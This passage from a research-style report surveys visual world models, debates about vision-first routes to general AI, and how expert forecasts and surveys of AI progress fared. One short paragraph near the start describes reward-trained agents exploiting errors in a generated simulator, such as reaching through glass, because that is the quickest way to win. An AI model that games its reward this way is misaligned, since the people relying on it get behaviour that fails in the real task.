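DeepMind hopes to use these worlds to train agents. In an announcement reprinted in Ubiratã Online's *AI world model now available for Ultra users in U.S*, Google says it had built agents for particular settings such as chess and Go, but that general AI has to cope with the diversity of the real world. OpenAI had a similar hope for Universe in 2016, but a world model can generate new environments on demand instead of drawing on existing software.

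Training agents inside world models has produced modest first results. In November 2025 DeepMind placed SIMA 2, a game-playing agent built on Gemini, in worlds newly generated by Genie 3. The agent could follow instructions there, and DeepMind reported that it could also improve with practice. Gemini suggested tasks and estimated the rewards, which eased the shortage of rewards that had held back Universe. Another DeepMind agent, Dreamer 4, learned a simulator of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised only inside that simulator. In the real game, it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of attempts. Obtaining one can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

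An agent that practises in a generated world can also learn behaviour that fails in the real one. If hands pass through glass in the simulator, as they did in Veo 3's videos, the agent may learn to reach through glass. An agent trained by reward is especially likely to find such errors, because exploiting them is often the quickest way to succeed.

### Disagreements in the 2026 white paper

Kataoka and colleagues wrote their white paper after a workshop on whether intelligence that comes from visual experience could lead to general AI. The contributors agree that vision should be more than an add-on to a language model, but they disagree on how to achieve this.

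Geirhos regards Veo 3 as "version 1.0" of a general visual model and expects larger successors to improve as GPT models did. Yuki Asano of the University of Technology Nuremberg instead wants a system that learns continuously from what it sees, as a baby does, and decides for itself what is new and what to remember. Language would come later, as a way to name things and give instructions. Developers of video models, by contrast, collect the data in advance, shuffle it, train on it and then leave the model essentially fixed. Asano's position is the most purely vision-first in the paper, but it is only a proposal, and networks that learn from a continuous stream tend to overwrite what they learned before. Asano concedes in a footnote that scaling up video generators is a reasonable bet for a practical form of visual intelligence.

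Shangzhe Wu of Cambridge and Jiajun Wu of Stanford question whether generating pixels is enough. A model can render a falling cup convincingly without representing its mass or friction. They want systems to recover such properties explicitly. A system that has identified a door's hinge, for example, can predict what will happen when someone pulls the handle. The failures of Kang's models support their doubt, but much larger models might do better. Their own solution still depends on language models. Coding agents write a program that describes an object, run it and compare the result with a picture. These agents rely heavily on the language models' prior knowledge of everyday objects and perform worse without it.

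Zhuang Liu of Princeton believes in scaling but expects it to take far more computing and data processing for vision than for text, in which people have already picked out what matters, as Levine also argued. He suggests that some visual abilities may need 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much as language pretraining. Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon notes that OpenAI has already discontinued Sora, apparently because it was too expensive to run, but he still bets that generators will replace methods such as JEPA.

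Yilun Du of Harvard argues that watching alone is not enough at any scale. He cites a classic experiment with pairs of kittens that saw nearly the same things. Only the kittens whose own movements controlled what they saw learned to guide their movements normally by sight. This is good evidence that action matters for kittens, but V-JEPA 2 needed only a small amount of robot data after learning from video.

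### How much of this is vision alone

Most of these systems depend on language, which makes them poor evidence for starting with vision. Google trained Veo 3 on clips with captions, many of them written by Gemini models, and another language model rewrites users' written instructions before the video model receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues think that language model probably solved the sudokus in their study. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles and robot navigation from the pictures alone, so the video model must have contributed something to those tasks. But its training captions already contained information about which parts of a scene people find worth mentioning. Atlas also learned from text, and Gemini models help to steer Genie 4.

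A few models have learned without captions. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley and Johns Hopkins, including Malik, trained a network to predict the next piece of an image in long sequences of pictures, without any text. To request a task such as edge detection, a user shows the network several photographs, each followed by a map of its edges, and then a new photograph. The network continues the sequence with a map of the new photograph's edges. GPT-3 learned from examples in its input in a similar way. But many of the training sequences contained such pairs, so the network had already practised several of the tasks.

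In 2025 researchers at Meta and New York University asked whether CLIP's advantage over image-only methods came from its captions or from its larger and more varied collection of pictures. They trained image-only networks with up to seven billion weights on two billion web images. When connected to a language model, the best of them answered questions about pictures about as well as CLIP. The networks themselves never received any language, although captions had guided the original selection of the images.

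The clearest evidence on physics comes from V-JEPA, which also learned from video without text. Researchers at Meta borrowed a method from studies of babies, who look longer at impossible events. They showed the model pairs of clips, one normal and one with an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured which clip it predicted worse. On one set of simulated scenes, V-JEPA identified the impossible clip 98% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Multimodal language models and a model that predicted pixels scored much closer to chance. V-JEPA did less well on two other sets, and noticing that an object has vanished is only an early step in understanding physics.

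The first Genie and Dreamer 4's simulator also learned without captions, but each was limited to a narrow range of games. Together, these models show that a network can learn to recognise objects, track them and predict some of their behaviour without language. None can do the range of intellectual tasks that GPT-3 could attempt in 2020, and the image-only networks still needed a language model to answer questions. Kataoka and colleagues consider it premature to ask whether visual intelligence has become a path to general AI. They first want to establish whether intelligence can emerge from visual experience at all, and they list abilities that would count as evidence, such as seeking out missing information and acting reliably in unfamiliar places.

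## What the forecasts got right and wrong

Kataoka and colleagues said in advance what would count as evidence for visual intelligence. Few earlier forecasters did, so readers have to decide in hindsight what the others predicted. The table shows how ten forecasts did on direction, method and timing. Direction is whether the forecaster was right about what machines would be able to do or have difficulty doing, method is whether the result came about in the expected way, and timing is whether it came about when expected.

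| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Direction | Method | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy, 2012 | Understanding the Obama photograph is "really, really far away" and may take a body | Models without bodies appeared to explain it in 2022 and 2023 | Right that it was hard | Wrong about the body | Probably too pessimistic |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2014 | Something will watch a YouTube video and tell its story by late 2019 | Gemini 1.5 Pro did roughly this in 2024 | Right | None named | Four years too optimistic |
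| Yann LeCun, 2014 | The decade's biggest applications will be dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots | Chatbots spread widely and driverless taxis in a few cities, but robots stayed rare | Mostly right | Right about learning without labels | Right, except for robots |
| Oren Etzioni, 2015 | Understanding language does not reduce to choosing a category or word | Next-token prediction produced good conversation | Mostly wrong | Right that planning needed more | No date |
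| Gary Marcus, 2015 | There may never be enough annotated data for language | Language models learned from text without annotation | Wrong | Right that no teacher was needed | No date |
| Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015 | An assistant taught through language will rival people in years, if not decades | ChatGPT, trained first on ordinary text, appeared in 2022 | Right | Wrong | Too vague to score |
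| Hinton, 2016 | Understanding jokes as well as people do may take "a very long time" | PaLM explained jokes in 2022, but GPT-4 still did worse than people | Right that it was hard | None named | Probably too pessimistic |
| OpenAI, 2016 | Practice on many programs will produce an agent that quickly masters new ones | Agents built on pretrained models began to do this in 2025 | Right | Half right | No date |
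| Jitendra Malik, 2020 | Language will be "the hardest nut to crack" | Models answered questions about novels while robots struggled to pick up a box | Wrong | Wrong for language, better for robots | No date |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that objects move with the table they stand on | ChatGPT could usually answer such questions that year | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong within a year |

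Four of the ten forecasts were wrong or mostly wrong about direction, and all four underestimated what a machine could learn from text. None of the ten described the method that worked, which was to predict ordinary text at great scale and add instructions, images and rewards afterwards. Only the two forecasts from 2014 had a deadline. Hinton seems to have expected machines to handle video before jokes, but PaLM explained jokes almost two years before Gemini 1.5 Pro summarised a silent film, although Hinton's standard for jokes was higher.

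### What the expert surveys asked

Surveys include forecasts from people whose remarks never became famous. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 when they expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The 170 people who replied gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

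The survey also asked which research approaches might contribute most, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, large datasets 36%, embodied systems 35% and robotics only 4%. The options included neither learning from text nor computer vision. Müller and Bostrom had wondered whether people who thought embodiment was crucial would predict later dates, but they found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

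The detailed answers are not very reliable. About 30 people ticked the option that no method would ever contribute, yet only two said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%. The results also depended on who responded. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on general AI. The conference group gave a median of 2040, and the most cited researchers gave 2050. In the conference group, 46% chose copying a whole human brain as a promising approach, but none of the most cited researchers did.

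A larger series of surveys began in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied. It used a stricter definition of HLMI, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the questions in late 2023 with researchers who had published at six venues.

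| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | Date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |

The change of definition may explain part of the jump from 2040 to 2061. The fall from 2060 to 2047 is more informative, since the question stayed the same and ChatGPT had appeared in between. But the same people's forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents apparently changed their minds about general AI much more than about the tasks it would have to do.

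The wording of the questions also has a large effect on the forecasts. In 2023, some respondents were asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for all tasks. Respondents asked for the year in which HLMI would have an even chance put it 17 years away on average, while those asked for the probability for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Both gaps are larger than the 14 years by which the forecast moved between 2016 and 2023.

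It is less clear who is missing from such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the later surveys, reports one bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI earlier than others, but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Only 15% of those invited in 2023 took part. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, whose results the *FAQ* describes as "coming soon".

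#### The newest survey

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about general AI in April and May 2026. According to its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the institute's expert panel would agree that general AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047.

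The Institute's definition covers only non-physical work and requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast of 2050 therefore looks surprisingly late, because the 2023 survey gave 2047 for a definition that also required physical tasks. The panel's forecasts of near-term progress were not obviously too cautious or too bold. The median expert expected the best model to reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, more than seven months before the end of the year.

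The panel's earlier results should be read with care. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), points out that the Institute asked what share of panellists would eventually describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid, but reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would therefore answer 20% despite seeing no chance of rapid progress. The 2026 question about general AI avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of one event, a majority vote.

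### Scoring the milestones

The 2016 survey is useful for testing experts' forecasts because it also included 32 narrower milestones, many of which were predicted to happen by now. Levermore (2023) scored them as of February 2023 and judged that ten had happened, compared with about nine implied by the experts' answers. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

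Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over all n forecasts. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had multiplied their time estimates by 1.5, and 0.29 if they had divided them by 1.5.

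The overall pace was therefore about right, but giving every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right share. The experts had some sense of which milestones would come first, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. Levermore tried only one shuffle, so the 0.31 partly reflects luck.

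More milestones have since reached their forecast dates or been achieved early. Each date in the table is the middle of 2016 plus the median number of years forecast in that year's survey.

| Milestone | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met by February 2026 |
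| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | Probably met in 2023, with GPT-4 |
| See a short video of a scene and show it from a new angle | 2028 | Met by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in November 2025 |
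| Find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, routinely and without help | 2059 | Partly met in 2026 |

The experts expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before they could match the best young mathematicians, but the mathematics came first. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90. Three months later, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) listed laundry folding among the household tasks closest to real use. But it found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and the milestone requires human speed.

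Assembly was further behind. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to be able to build any LEGO set by about 2024. Rivière and Denain looked at robotic assembly of IKEA furniture instead and placed it at an early research stage. In the closest demonstration they found, a robot held wooden planks in position while a person did all the screwing. The survey respondents also expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest runners over five kilometres by about 2028, so that forecast is not yet due.

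Mathematics produced the largest error. In 2023 the respondents gave an even chance that AI would solve long-standing problems, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but it took three. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. He and Claude had written it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

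Later forecasters did only a little better. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the Riemann proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

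The 2016 milestone for mathematical research is only partly met, because it requires the machine to choose its own theorems and work alone. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the early steps, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

### Four explanations for the errors

#### Treating the child as a template

Karpathy in 2012, Malik in 2020 and the Facebook roadmap, with its simulated kindergarten, all started from how people learn. The popularity of cognitive science in Müller and Bostrom's survey suggests that many researchers thought similarly. Children need bodies and attentive adults to learn, so it was natural to expect that machines would too.

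Marcus is a counterexample to this explanation. He also took a small child as his model, but he noticed that toddlers learn language without explicit lessons, and this part of his forecast held up. Forecasters went wrong by misjudging which features of childhood were essential, not simply by using a child as their model. The explanation also doesn't account for the dates in the surveys, where respondents who considered bodies important did not expect general AI to take longer.

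#### Undervaluing unlabelled text

This explanation fits the four forecasts that were wrong about direction. Marcus looked for annotated data, while LeCun and Malik thought that text left out too much about the physical world. Dan Roth was among the researchers who came closer. In The Gradient's *NLP’s generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it* (2018), Ana Marasović describes a workshop where Roth argued that there would never be enough annotated data for every language task, but that data created for other reasons contained many useful hints. For example, names that appear at the same time in newspapers in different languages help a program learn how to spell a name in another alphabet.

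Mikolov knew from word2vec how much a model could learn from raw text, yet his roadmap introduced large text collections only late. His stated worry was about the limits of large fixed networks, not the value of text.

#### Underestimating scale

Doubts that scale alone would lead to general AI were common. Karpathy didn't believe that more data and a better algorithm would be enough, and the roadmap questioned whether a huge network could develop the right structure. By 2023 opinion had changed. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been with half as much of each input. The respondents thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and less effort by researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least.

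But OpenAI's Universe was also a bet on scale, and it failed because its agents earned too few rewards. Scale helped once researchers had next-token prediction, a training task that gave the network something to learn from every word. A forecaster who simply believed in scale in 2016 might well have funded game-playing agents.

#### Assuming that a missing ability needs a new principle

The workshop Marasović describes took place in June 2018, the same month OpenAI published GPT-1. Yejin Choi, a language researcher, showed a hotel review generated by a typical language model of the time. The review recommended the hotel to anyone who wanted "to be in the heart of the action", repeated the phrase, and then warned that this was not the place for them. Choi called such models "a mouth without a brain". Marasović concluded that researchers should build common sense and more assumptions about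 language into their networks.

Two years later GPT-3, trained on the same task as Choi's example, predicting the next word, wrote coherent paragraphs without a separate store of common sense. Choi had described the 2018 models accurately but wrongly assumed that fixing them required a different kind of approach.

Attention is a case on the other side. It was a new mechanism, and GPT-3 depended on it. Later, planning and mathematics improved a great deal when developers added rewards to pretraining. So the people who asked for new ideas were sometimes right, but the useful ideas were general ways of learning, not built-in knowledge of grammar or cheeseburgers. (The cheeseburger comes from another of Choi's examples, the headline "Cheeseburger stabbing", which people understand because they know that a cheeseburger can't stab anyone.)

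#### What the four explanations leave out

Three of the four explanations address why people were too pessimistic, especially about language. A wrong template could in principle cause errors in either direction, but none of the four explains why Hinton was too optimistic about video or why the surveyed experts were too optimistic about laundry. Malik's warning about successful first steps fits both cases better. Early captioning programs and robot demonstrations showed the easy part of the task, and reliability took much longer.

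The abilities AI gained early were mostly those that people had written down in quantity or that a program could check. Code and mathematics meet both conditions, while folding a shirt meets neither, since no large record exists of the forces that hands apply to cloth. This pattern describes the milestones well, but researchers found it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on open forecasts. Understanding AI raises the open question of whether the ability that proved the Riemann hypothesis will carry over to ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding.

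### How people and money moved

Submissions to the main conferences do not support the claim that researchers left vision for language after 2018. Submissions to CVPR, the largest vision conference, rose from about 1,900 in 2012 to about 13,000 in 2025, while those to ACL, the main language conference, rose from about 900 to more than 8,000. Language grew somewhat faster proportionally, but vision remained larger. These totals do not show how many researchers switched fields, and the boundary has blurred because many CVPR papers now concern vision-language models.

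Documents from the time show a clearer change inside laboratories. OpenAI treated language as one project among several in 2016, but by 2020 it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft. Investors have since put money into vision-first companies such as LeCun's and Fei-Fei Li's, though far less than into language models. This report has no comparable count of how many people changed fields, so claims that large numbers did are based on impressions.

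Methods moved between language and vision research more visibly than people did. In June 2023, Xie, Wei and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Huawei, asked in *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* what vision could learn from GPT. They argued that chasing higher scores on the usual vision tests could lead researchers away from general AI. They proposed instead to train an agent in stages, as chatbots are trained. The agent would explore a simulated world and learn to predict the next frames, as GPT predicts words, and people would then teach it to follow instructions. Genie and V-JEPA 2-AC later implemented parts of this plan. The paper is an opinion piece, but it is good evidence of what some vision researchers thought within months of ChatGPT's release.

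Recollections are weaker evidence than records from the time. Mikolov remembers recognising the promise of generated text in 2007, but his roadmap is better evidence of what he would have bet on in 2015. He may have believed in language models without believing they were enough. Karpathy's memory that he always doubted games as a route to general AI has more support, because he was working on web tasks at OpenAI in 2016.

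### The limits of scoring old forecasts

The ten forecasts in the first table are not a random sample. People still read Karpathy's post partly because later models appeared to meet its challenge, and LeCun's remark about pushing a table became well known because ChatGPT's answers soon contradicted it. Thousands of researchers said things about AI between 2012 and 2022 that nobody has repeated. The share of these ten forecasts that proved right is therefore weak evidence of how well experts forecast in general, and the surveys are better evidence.

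A vaguely worded forecast is hard to prove wrong. "Years, if not decades" would have fit almost any outcome between 2017 and 2050. Even the survey's milestones are open to dispute. *Atari early*, a note by the survey's organisers, treated the Atari milestone as met ahead of time by DeepMind's Agent57, but Levermore marked it as unmet in 2023. Levermore estimated that between 7 and 15 milestones had been met, a range wide enough to change the assessment of the experts' forecasts.

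Accuracy in short-term forecasts may also be a poor guide to accuracy in long-term ones. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected general AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups agreed on much of what would happen within a year but disagreed about what it would lead to, so their scores for that year could not show which group was right about the long term.

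The routes that lost are the hardest to judge. Deep learning had its first great success in vision and its latest in language, and in 2023 a panel that included Malik asked whether there were intrinsic reasons for this or whether it was "artifactual", a product of circumstances (Purdue University, *Is Computer Vision and Robotics amenable to ChatGPTification?*, 2023). The experiments on predicting pixels suggest an intrinsic difference, since the same design needed far more computing on images than on text, but they don't show that the visual route could not have worked. There is hardly any evidence about other ideas, such as Facebook's roadmap, because so few people tried them.
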